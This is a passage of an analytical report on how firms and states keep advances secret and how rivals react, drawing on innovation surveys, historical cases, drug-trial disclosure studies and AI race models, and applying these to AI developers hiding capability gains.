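Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing to rate, from 1 to 7, how well different methods protect the advantage a firm gains from an innovation. Secrecy averaged 4.3 for new production processes, compared with 3.5 for patents. For new products, patents averaged 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. Lead time, a head start over competitors, scored higher than both, at 5.1 for processes and 5.4 for products.

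A firm wants customers to see a new product, and competitors can then buy one and study it. But the firm can keep a new process inside the factory.

Patents worked best where firms could easily prove infringement. Managers in the drug industry rated the effectiveness of product patents at 6.5, while those in computers rated it at 3.4. A drug firm can readily establish whether a competitor's molecule matches its patented one, but engineers can argue for years about whether two electronic components do the same job in the same way.

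In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) reported a larger survey from 1994, with answers from 1,478 laboratories. They asked managers to estimate what share of their recent innovations each method had effectively protected. The table gives the average percentages for some industries.

| Industry | Products: secrecy | Products: patents | Products: lead time | Processes: secrecy | Processes: patents |
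|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous chemicals | 71 | 40 | 56 | 76 | 27 |
| Semiconductors | 60 | 27 | 53 | 58 | 23 |
| Drugs | 54 | 50 | 50 | 68 | 36 |
| Medical equipment | 51 | 55 | 58 | 49 | 34 |
| Communications equipment | 47 | 26 | 66 | 35 | 15 |
| Computers | 44 | 41 | 61 | 43 | 30 |
| Whole sample | 51 | 35 | 53 | 51 | 23 |

Secrecy became much more important to large firms between 1983 and 1994. Cohen and colleagues compared surveys from those two years, using the large firms in the 33 industries that both covered. Secrecy ranked among the top two ways to protect a new product in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. For processes, the number of industries rose from 12 to 31.

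The two surveys used different questions and scales, which could explain some of the change. But respondents to a smaller government survey in 1995, which used a scale like the older one, also ranked secrecy well above patents. Cohen and colleagues did not know the cause, but they suggested that competition had grown and that a firm can adopt secrecy faster and more cheaply than it can build a lead in manufacturing. "One advantage of secrecy is it is cheap," an executive told them. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time, however, rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

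More recent data from the US Census Bureau cover software and services as well as manufacturing. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used the Bureau's surveys from 2008 to 2015, which went to more than 40,000 firms a year and oversampled those that do research. About 52% of the firms rated trade secrets at least somewhat important, compared with 35% for ordinary patents. The figures were 67% and 44% in information technology, and 76% and 70% in the life sciences. Firms that valued one kind of protection tended to value the others too, so many of them probably patent some parts of an invention and keep the rest secret.

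The survey results are managers' opinions, and an average over innovations can mislead if a few of them earn most of the money. A company might keep nine minor improvements secret and patent the one that earns most of its revenue. The survey questions were also about how firms protect an innovation, which mostly concerns hiding methods. A firm that advertises a new product on television can still truthfully report that it relies on secrecy. The results are therefore good evidence that firms guard their methods, but weak evidence about how often they hide the fact that they have made an advance.

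### When chemists learned to analyse each other's products

Firms give up secrecy when it stops working, as the American chemical industry did in the nineteenth century. In *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, Moser (2015) summarises her research on world's fair catalogues, which list both patented and unpatented inventions. At the London exhibition of 1851, inventors had patented 11% of the British exhibits and 15% of the American ones. Among the British exhibits, the patented share was under 5% for chemicals, 10% for scientific instruments and at least a fifth for manufacturing machinery. Competitors could learn how a machine worked by taking it apart, but they could not easily tell how a chemist had made a compound.

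American and British patent laws were very different, yet inventors in the two countries used patents in the same industries and avoided them in the same industries. Countries without any patent law specialised in goods that were hard to copy. Switzerland had no patent law in 1851 but sent twice as many exhibits per head to the Great Exhibition in London as other European countries.

The publication of the periodic table in 1869 helped chemists become much better at working out what a substance contained. Moser's *Innovation without Patents*, a study of more than 8,000 British and American exhibits from 1851 to 1915, found that inventors were most likely to patent where rivals could easily reverse-engineer a product. As advances in chemistry made secrecy less effective, chemical inventors turned to patents, while inventors in other industries did not. Moser's *Do Patents Weaken the Localization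 of Innovations?* (2011) found that American chemical innovation became less geographically concentrated afterwards. This may be because distant chemists could learn from patents what only the inventor's neighbours might otherwise have learned.

The catalogues leave out inventions that were kept completely hidden, since their inventors would not have exhibited them. Some exhibits may also have gone unpatented because their inventors thought them worth too little to protect, rather than to keep them secret. But neither problem would easily explain why chemists in particular changed their behaviour when they did.

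### The Chamberlen forceps

In the first half of the seventeenth century, a member of the Chamberlen family, who practised midwifery in England, invented forceps that could deliver a baby stuck in the birth canal. The common method at the time was to fasten hooks in the child's head. Donaldson (1912), in *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps*, credits the invention to Peter Chamberlen and says the family kept it secret for three or four generations.

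The Chamberlens hid the instrument but were willing to say that they had something valuable. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* includes a letter about their old house in Essex, where a later resident opened a trapdoor in a closet and found two bags of instruments, along with a petition to the House of Commons. In the petition, the writer lamented the deaths caused by ignorant midwives, claimed that he and his sons knew how to deliver women safely, and hinted that he would disclose the method for a sum of money.

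In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to sell the secret. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, recounts that Chamberlen tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the greatest obstetrician of the day. The patient was a very short woman with rickets, a disease that can deform the pelvis. Chamberlen failed and fatally ruptured her uterus. He soon left France, and in 1672 he published an English translation of Mauriceau's textbook, with a preface that criticised the use of hooks. He then built a large practice and became very rich.

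A buyer who saw the forceps could have had them copied, so Chamberlen had to persuade buyers with results alone, and one disastrous demonstration ruined the sale. Using the secret proved much more profitable than selling it. The family was in a similar position to an AI company that has announced a model but not released it, because outsiders knew of a capability they could neither inspect nor use.

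Other practitioners eventually ended the secret by making their own forceps and describing them in print. According to *The Principles and Practice of Obstetric Medicine*, an account of Dusée's forceps appeared in 1733, and William Giffard's book followed in 1734, after his death. Bartlett's *The Mechanics of the Obstetrical Forceps* names Giffard's forceps as the first to be both described and pictured. It isn't clear how many of these makers had heard something about the Chamberlens' design and how many had worked it out themselves.

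The Chamberlens kept the forceps secret for about a century, and Phillips thought the family would never be forgiven. White notes in *The Obstetrical Forceps* that practitioners made many useful modifications once the instrument became widely known. Donaldson calls the original "a crude affair" and describes how later makers lengthened the shaft and added a curve to fit the pelvis. The Chamberlens kept their income but missed out on other people's improvements, and patients elsewhere went without the forceps.

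One case can't show how long secrets usually last, and this one is famous partly because the secret lasted so long. Many other inventors' secrets must have leaked within a year, and few historians would have had reason to write about them.

### When the law changed what firms had to reveal

Changes in the law give better evidence about the effects of secrecy, because they affect many firms at once and the firms don't choose them.

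The US Patent Office used to keep an application secret until it granted a patent, which often took years. A law passed in 1999 requires it to publish most applications after 18 months. Applicants can avoid this only by giving up patent protection abroad. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with patents on the same inventions in Europe, where the law did not apply. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests they were duplicating each other's work less. Listed firms whose patents had taken longer to be granted raised their research spending by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay.

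Some of the faster citation is almost automatic, since nobody can cite an application they can't read. The average effect also doesn't show that some firms lost out. Angenendt and Ganglmair cite work by Kim and Valentine, who found that the effect on a firm's innovation depended on whether it gained more from reading its competitors' applications than it lost by revealing its own. They also cite evidence that start-ups became more likely to receive venture capital once their applications were public, so forced disclosure helped some of the firms subject to it.

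A 2011 reform in the United States gave firms that were slow to file for patents a reason to publish their research. Patents had gone to the first person to invent something, but the new law awarded them to the first inventor to file, which put slow filers at a disadvantage. An idea that is already in print is no longer new, so publishing a paper can stop a competitor from patenting it. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) found that after the reform, firms published more scientific papers on technologies in which they were slow to file. Their competitors had more patent applications rejected for lack of novelty or for obviousness.

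The response was stronger where competition was more intense and where inventors changed jobs more often, which probably gave firms a better idea of how far behind they were. The study supports the idea that firms disclose strategically, although the extra rejections might partly reflect how crowded those technologies had become. AI developers rarely depend on patents, but a lagging one might publish for a similar reason, to stop the leader from profiting from a method nobody else has.

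In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government placed under secrecy orders during the Second World War. An order stopped the Patent Office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The government issued orders most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

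The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also made it harder to commercialise the inventions and build on them. Affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders ended. This is some of the best evidence that even temporary secrecy can do lasting harm. But the government picked these inventions because they mattered to the war, and their fields would have changed a great deal after 1945 anyway. Firms that choose secrecy can also end it when it does them too much harm, while these inventors could not.

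### Who announces early

Under the 18-month rule, applicants can choose for a time whether to keep a filing secret or announce it. Angenendt and Ganglmair collected 1,797 press releases from 2015 to 2021 in which firms announced their own pending applications. They had predicted that the choice would depend on how rivals compete and how similar their research is. In some industries, a firm cuts output when it learns that a rival has become more efficient, so the rival gains by announcing. In others, the firm competes harder, usually by cutting prices, so the rival does better to keep quiet.

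At least one announcement appeared in 35% of the industries where rivals back off and in 30% of those where rivals fight. That gap could be due to chance. The pattern becomes clearer after accounting for the share of very small firms in each industry. Industries with many small firms had more announcements, probably because small firms need to attract investors.

Angenendt and Ganglmair inferred how firms compete from the quarterly accounts of listed companies, which is a rough method. They also counted announcements but not the applications that firms kept secret, so an industry with more announcements may simply have more to announce.

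### Biotechnology companies go quiet

Biotechnology companies have recently been hiding what they are working on, which is closer to hiding a capability gain than anything in the surveys. A July 2026 report excerpted in OODA Loop's *U.S. Biotechs Are Keeping More Secrets to Beat Copycats in China* describes Steve Potts, who runs Breakthru Medicine, a company developing drugs for hard-to-treat cancers. He won't say what the drugs are in case a Chinese company gets to market first. He hasn't presented at academic conferences, and instead of pitching to venture capital firms, he raises money from universities and a few wealthy people he trusts.

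Drug companies fear that a competitor can start later and still finish first. Fierce Biotech cites estimates that Chinese companies recruit trial patients two to three times as fast as American ones and run trials for about half the cost or less. In 2019 the Stanford researcher Irv Weissman published a paper describing CD24, a promising target for cancer drugs. Pheast Therapeutics, a company built on that work, began its first human trial in April 2025. Antengene, a Shanghai company, had begun testing its own CD24 drug in 2023.

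A company can't hide a research programme just by not announcing it. Dean Farmer, a lawyer who advises biotechnology companies, told Fierce Biotech that many of them wrongly think they are hidden. Competitors read conference abstracts, entries in the federal register of clinical trials and even job advertisements. Farmer sometimes advises a client to file a cheap patent application on a drug it plans to abandon, so that competitors pursue the wrong drug. If enough companies do this, their real filings will become less informative too.

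These reports show that some companies make sacrifices for secrecy, since Potts has given up the usual sources of money. They don't show how many companies do the same, or whether secrecy works. Antengene might have chosen CD24 without Weissman's paper, and a patient trial will reveal most of a company's plans anyway. Not all Western drug companies regard Chinese speed as a threat, either. Axios' *Biopharma divides over China response* (2026) quotes a report that China is now the main source of drugs that Western companies license.

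### How long could an AI secret last?

Where secrets lasted, the product did not reveal the method, few people knew the method, and outsiders were slow to discover it. AI developers can usually count only on their products hiding part of the method.

Manufacturers found processes easiest to hide, and a training method is a process. But a rival can still copy some of a released model's abilities by distillation, much as better analysis helped chemists copy each other's compounds. Chemists could patent their compounds, while AI developers mostly have to restrict access to their models.

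The number of people who know is a bigger problem. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of giving the secret away in any year. A family of five would keep it for 20 years on average, but a company where 500 people know it would keep it for about ten weeks. An AI developer can let its whole staff use a model while telling only a few how it works, so it should be able to keep the method secret for much longer than the model's existence.

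Employees also take what they know to their next job. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, for example. Both companies are based in California, which generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Some other states have let employers block a move if the employee would "inevitably disclose" trade secrets. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu compared inventors in states that adopted this doctrine with inventors elsewhere, and found that it harmed innovation. But they measured innovation by patents, and firms with better-protected secrets may patent less without innovating less. Stronger rules might help an AI company keep its methods secret, while perhaps harming its own research.

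Independent discovery limits how long any of these precautions can keep a method secret. If rivals would find the method by themselves in a year on average, even the most careful company can't expect to keep it secret for longer than that. If 500 people know the method, the secret lasts two months on average. Telling only 50 people extends that to eight months, and telling only five extends it to just over eleven.

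The Chamberlens kept their secret for decades because few people were working on the same problem. AI developers have many well-funded rivals trying similar ideas. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of comparable ability, and published its method. Counting the ten months it kept the work secret before the release, OpenAI had a little over a year before anyone could read how to build something similar. The release probably helped DeepSeek by proving that such a model was possible, so rivals might have taken longer if OpenAI had kept o1 in-house.

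## How do rivals react to progress they see, suspect or miss?

DeepSeek could study a product that OpenAI had put on sale. Rivals often have much less information, perhaps a press release, a rumour or nothing. The most detailed evidence about how rivals react comes from drug companies, which must list most of their clinical trials in a public register.

### Drug companies watching each other's trials

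When a company starts testing a drug on people, its competitors learn that the drug did well in laboratory and animal tests. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual research projects to study how competitors respond. Companies invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival disclosed an early trial there, and more after a weak rival did. A likely explanation is that both disclosures suggest the area is promising, but only the strong rival seems likely to reach the market first.

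In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found a similar split in how companies reacted to rivals' Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in a few hundred patients. The table shows how a company's probability of starting its own Phase 2 trial changed, in percentage points, when the number of rival successes or failures rose by one standard deviation.

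| Rival drugs | More successes | More failures |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the body the same way | +1.65 | −1.17 |
| Belong to the same broad therapeutic class | −1.08 | +1.86 |

If a rival's drug works the same way as the company's, the rival's success suggests the company's drug will work too. A success elsewhere in the class mostly means the market is getting more crowded. Angenendt and Ganglmair's model of patent announcements predicts a similar difference.

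In *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?*, Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2019) found that companies were more likely to abandon an ongoing drug trial if more competitors had disclosed results from closely related trials. These disclosures may have discouraged them, but some may have learned that their own drug was unlikely to work.

### Waiting, and going quiet

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its rules on reporting trial results. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies then reported 78% of completed Phase 2 trials within two years, up from 68%. For unsuccessful trials, the share rose from 60% to 75%. But companies also slowed down. The median Phase 2 trial took about 900 days, up from about 700, and companies followed fewer than half of Phase 1 trials with another trial within a year, down from nearly 70%.

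Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from each other, and their model shows why waiting can be profitable. Suppose a drug trial costs 3, has a 40% chance of success, and earns 10 if it succeeds. Running it now yields an average profit of 1. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that a rival's drug and the company's own will either both succeed or both fail, and that otherwise their results are independent. If the rival goes first and succeeds, the company's chance of success rises to 70% and its average profit to 4. If the rival fails, the chance falls to 20% and the company saves its money by not running the trial.

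Seeing the rival's result first is therefore worth 1.6 on average, or 1.44 if the delay reduces its value by 10%, which is still more than running the trial now is worth. If the rival were certain to keep its result secret, waiting would be worth only 0.9. In this example, which ignores competition for customers, the company should wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 19% likely to publish. Each company would prefer the other to go first.

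Much of this evidence compares trials before and after 2017, and other things may have changed at the same time. But companies became less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported only after the new rules, which suggests the rules played a part. AI developers have less reason to wait, since they can't count on rivals to publish their methods.

A rival's success can also make a company more secretive. Kao's *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (2022) studied clinical trials that began between 2007 and 2019. Companies can't predict exactly when the FDA will approve a promising rival drug, so Kao used the timing of these approvals to separate the effect of competition from other differences between diseases. After a rival's approval, companies were 13% less likely to report their own trial results. The published version, *Information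 Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (2025), gives the same figure.

Kao found the drop among both good and poor projects, so companies weren't only hiding failures. They also became less likely to design trials whose results would be useful to rivals. Kao estimates that without the effect of competition, companies would have disclosed results from another 1,374 trials. If AI companies behave the same way, an impressive release by one may lead the others to say less about their own work.

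### Six million device reports

Bad news about rivals can slow research too. In 2019 the FDA ended an exemption that had kept some medical device makers' reports of injuries and malfunctions out of public view, and released 6 million of those reports. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that the rate of innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mostly because of what firms learned about competitors' products. The new devices were more incremental, but safer and of higher quality.

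The decline may have occurred because firms making similar devices took the reports as a warning about their own designs rather than as an opportunity to exploit a competitor's faults. It was smaller in markets without close substitutes, where a firm could learn less about its own product from a competitor's faults. The study is only indirect evidence about hidden progress, since the reports concerned the safety of devices already on sale, but it does show that firms can react strongly to information about their rivals that regulators had held back.

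### When contestants can copy the leader

A series of 19 programming contests allows a comparison between open and closed research on similar problems. Contestants submitted 45,914 programs for optimisation tasks that are too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time. In the earlier contests, contestants could see each other's solutions, but in later ones the organisers hid them for the first two days. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in the open phases as in hidden phases of the same length.

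Yin and Wang explain this by distinguishing small improvements from fresh starts. A contestant who can see the best program can improve one part of it, while one who can't has to refine a weaker program or try something new. In data-science contests where solutions stayed private, the record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate. For everyone else, the chance that an attempt would set a record fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts so far, so it was about a tenth as high at the thousandth attempt as at the hundredth.

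A record can be a tiny improvement, so 2.3 times as many records doesn't mean 2.3 times as much progress. Yin and Wang also didn't measure how hard contestants worked, so the result doesn't show whether seeing the leader encouraged or discouraged them. The result is evidence of spillover, but an AI company that announces a model without releasing the weights or the method gives its rivals much less to copy than these contestants had.

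### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) came closer to measuring how people respond to a rival's lead. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payoff from any single round.

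Unsafe moves increased a winner's risk of losing everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a winner's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The experimenters had planned to test whether players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% instead of 60%, and whether players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If two players were level and one had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised that player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

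The effect of falling behind was less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This estimate is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis ignores players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han say they had not planned these analyses, and they warn against reading the associations as causal.

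The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that people match a rival's risky move, and weak evidence that being behind makes them reckless. The players always saw each other's progress. The best-known examples of rivals reacting to progress they could only suspect come from the Cold War and the Second World War.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted of mass production, claiming in 1959 that one factory had made 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Americans knew the missile worked but had no reliable count. Their intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 by the early 1960s.

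In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. The early Soviet missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so the Soviet Union had built very few while it worked on better ones.

By then the United States had sped up two new missile programmes, Minuteman and Polaris. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, ordered this early in his presidency. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

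The gap can't explain the whole build-up, since some of the most important decisions came after the new estimate. The air force wanted more missiles anyway, and no politician wanted to look weak. But McNamara's account suggests that uncertainty about future Soviet production still mattered after satellites had shown how many missiles existed.

The Soviet Union had revealed an advance in missiles but concealed its size, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged Americans to assume it was large. In *Selective Disclosure*, a report on American defence strategy, Mahnken (2020) says that states conceal military capabilities to delay a rival's response and may reveal them to provoke one. Khrushchev seems to have wanted the respect that a large arsenal would bring without paying for it, but the Americans responded as though he had built it.

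Planning for the worst can be reasonable when a mistake would be disastrous. In the earlier example of two AI labs, lab B pursued only if it thought the chance that lab A had advanced was above 50%. Suppose being caught unprepared would do so much harm that pursuit was worth 30 units to B instead of 5 when A had advanced. B would then pursue at any probability above about 7%. A rival with that much at stake will speed up on very weak evidence, and its competitor's silence will do little to reassure it.

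In October 1961 the American government made its nuclear lead public, but the Soviet Union didn't give up the race. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to offset American superiority.

### The missing fission papers

Silence can also alert a rival when it breaks a familiar pattern. Physicists published freely on nuclear fission in 1939. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and in 1940 American scientists set up a committee to hold back sensitive papers.

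Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger, and reported this in an American journal in 1940. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

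The missing papers were good but not conclusive evidence of a secret bomb project, because many physicists had left their usual research for other war work, such as radar. Suppose Flyorov had initially put the chance of such a project at 20%. If a project would certainly have stopped the papers, and other war work had a 25% chance of doing so, the silence should have raised his estimate to 50%. If physicists in the field had published so rarely that a gap had an 80% chance of appearing without a bomb project, his estimate should have risen only to about 24%. Silence about training methods would therefore reveal more from an AI company that had always published them than from one that never had.

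Flyorov's letter is a better example of inferring a rival's progress from silence than of responding to that silence. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on bomb research since 1941, so Stalin had better evidence than the absence of published papers. He approved a small research programme in the autumn of 1942, but began an all-out effort only in August 1945, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and removed any doubt that the weapon worked.

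Wartime secrecy may also have kept the Germans from learning that pure graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's group in New York found this in 1940, and at Szilard's urging they didn't publish the measurement. In Germany Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure, and judged it unsuitable. The German project chose heavy water instead, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much publication would have helped the Germans, because at least one German physicist suspected the impurities and army officials thought purer graphite would cost too much. A particular measurement like this one is harder for a rival to guess than the existence of a project.

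### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumour

OpenAI has been unusually frank about reacting to a rumour. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, and launched their effort the same day. They first set their agents to work on every Millennium problem still open, along with some other important problems.

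About 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. The group that found the solution had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

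The rumour grew out of work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI wrongly believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned of its mistake only when it contacted them after checking its own proof. As in the missile gap, a competitor reacted to an exaggerated idea of what its rival had, although OpenAI went on to make the advance itself.

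The rumour seems to have affected when OpenAI started more than what it worked on. OpenAI did not single out Navier–Stokes until its own agents had solved the Euler problem. It gives a second reason for starting, a sudden improvement in an internal model it had been training since August 28. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, whatever it had heard. The rumour might have brought the attempt forward by a few days or by several months, but OpenAI's account doesn't make clear which.

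Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about whether unpublished work by outside mathematicians contributed to OpenAI's solution. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the episode would involve some spillover as well as pursuit.

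### Before and after Mythos

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme at first looks like a clear response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Two days later, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of partners (*Scoop*, 2026). On April 14, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work, and opened its access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) presented this as a contest between the two companies.

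However, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) shows that the programme began on February 5, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and that it already included an invitation-only scheme for security researchers who needed more capable or less restricted models. OpenAI announced the April expansion in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which says the company was preparing for stronger models of its own over the next few months and doesn't mention Anthropic. The omission is weak evidence either way, because a company has little reason to credit a competitor for its plans.

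Announcements also coincide by chance. A company that announces cybersecurity news once a month has more than a one-in-five chance of doing so in any given week. OpenAI could hardly have planned, trained and tested a new model in the seven days after April 7, but it could have brought forward a launch or admitted more users than intended. It could have started reacting earlier, since the press had reported on Mythos weeks before Anthropic announced it. Internal schedules from March would show whether OpenAI changed the April date or the size of the programme.

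OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, is even less likely to have been a response to Mythos Preview. On April 30 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI took less than a month, so GPT-5.5 must have been well into development when Anthropic made the estimate.

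Anthropic apparently failed to see how close its rival was. Its estimate of its lead may have been partly promotional, since a longer lead made its restricted release look more useful to defenders. But if Anthropic believed the estimate, it misjudged how much time defenders had because OpenAI's progress was internal. In June OpenAI updated its specialised cybersecurity model, which Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described as a rival to Mythos.

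### Discouragement or pursuit?

The drug studies contain the best evidence of discouragement. Companies invested less when a strong rival entered their area, and started fewer trials when competing drugs in the same class succeeded. A drug company that loses one race can move its money to another disease. Companies invested more after a weak rival's announcement, which is closer to pursuit, as is the response to a success with the same kind of drug. Delaying a trial to learn from a rival's results is neither discouragement nor pursuit, because the company slows down without having fallen behind.

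The missile build-up and the Soviet bomb programme fit pursuit. The imitation of Unsafe moves in the laboratory and the timing of OpenAI's decision to start on the Millennium problems fit it less certainly. The superpowers couldn't move to a different contest, and the leading AI developers would find it difficult. Those developers also use similar methods, so they are more like companies testing the same kind of drug than companies that merely sell to the same patients. What OpenAI did after Mythos could also be pursuit, but the public record doesn't establish that OpenAI was responding to Mythos.

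In the drug studies, progress that competitors could see in a register or a published result discouraged them. A boast or a rumour was sometimes enough to make rivals pursue an advance. A developer that hides an advance therefore can't count on discouraging anyone, but may still provoke pursuit if word gets out. The historical record probably exaggerates this difference, because a company that hears a rumour and quietly drops a project leaves little for historians or reporters to find.

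## Does hidden progress make a race faster and more dangerous?

A rumour of a rival's progress can make a developer hurry. Researchers who have modelled dangerous races disagree about whether it would be safer if all developers knew exactly how far along the others were. In some models, developers take more risks when they know more about each other, while in others, secrecy stops them from slowing down together. All of these models assume that a disaster would hurt the winner and the losers alike.

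### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

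A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures the teams' *enmity*. If *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Teams choose their safety level only once, and the equilibrium depends on what they know when they choose. The table gives the winner's safety level, which can't exceed 1, and the risk of disaster in two examples, each with two teams.

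| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk if *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Risk if *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability, with the leader ahead by *d* | *d*/*e* | 42% | 42% |

In the first example, with enmity at its maximum, each team has an even chance of winning if the teams know nothing. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by five percentage points. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ten points to the risk of disaster, an average loss of five points. The gain and loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

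A team that knows it is weak loses little by cutting precautions, because they matter to it only if it wins, which it probably won't. In this example, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. Disasters mostly happen when both teams are weak, because then the winner also has a low safety level.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the safety level the leader can keep depends on the size of its lead, *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the team behind can overtake by setting its own level a little below *s* − *d*. Winning this way would be worth about *s* − *d* to that team, while losing would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays whenever *s* is above *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level no higher than that to stay in front.

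Publicity can therefore help or harm. If the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5 and each knows only its own, the winner has a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If they learn how close they are, the risk rises to 90%. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.4, learning the gap reduces the risk from 25% to zero, because the leader can take every precaution and still win. Over all the possible pairs in this example, publicity adds more risk than it removes.

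The second example shows that this can reverse. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level that a given lead supports, but raises the level a team chooses when capabilities are private by only a third. Armstrong and colleagues find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with risk-taking. The number of teams matters too. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%, so making private capabilities public hardly changes the risk.

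The model's best-known result, that ignorance is safest, depends on teams not knowing their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A developer that hides a strong internal model in 2026 knows that it has one, so the relevant comparison is between the second and third rows of the table, where the difference is smaller and either case can be the safer one.

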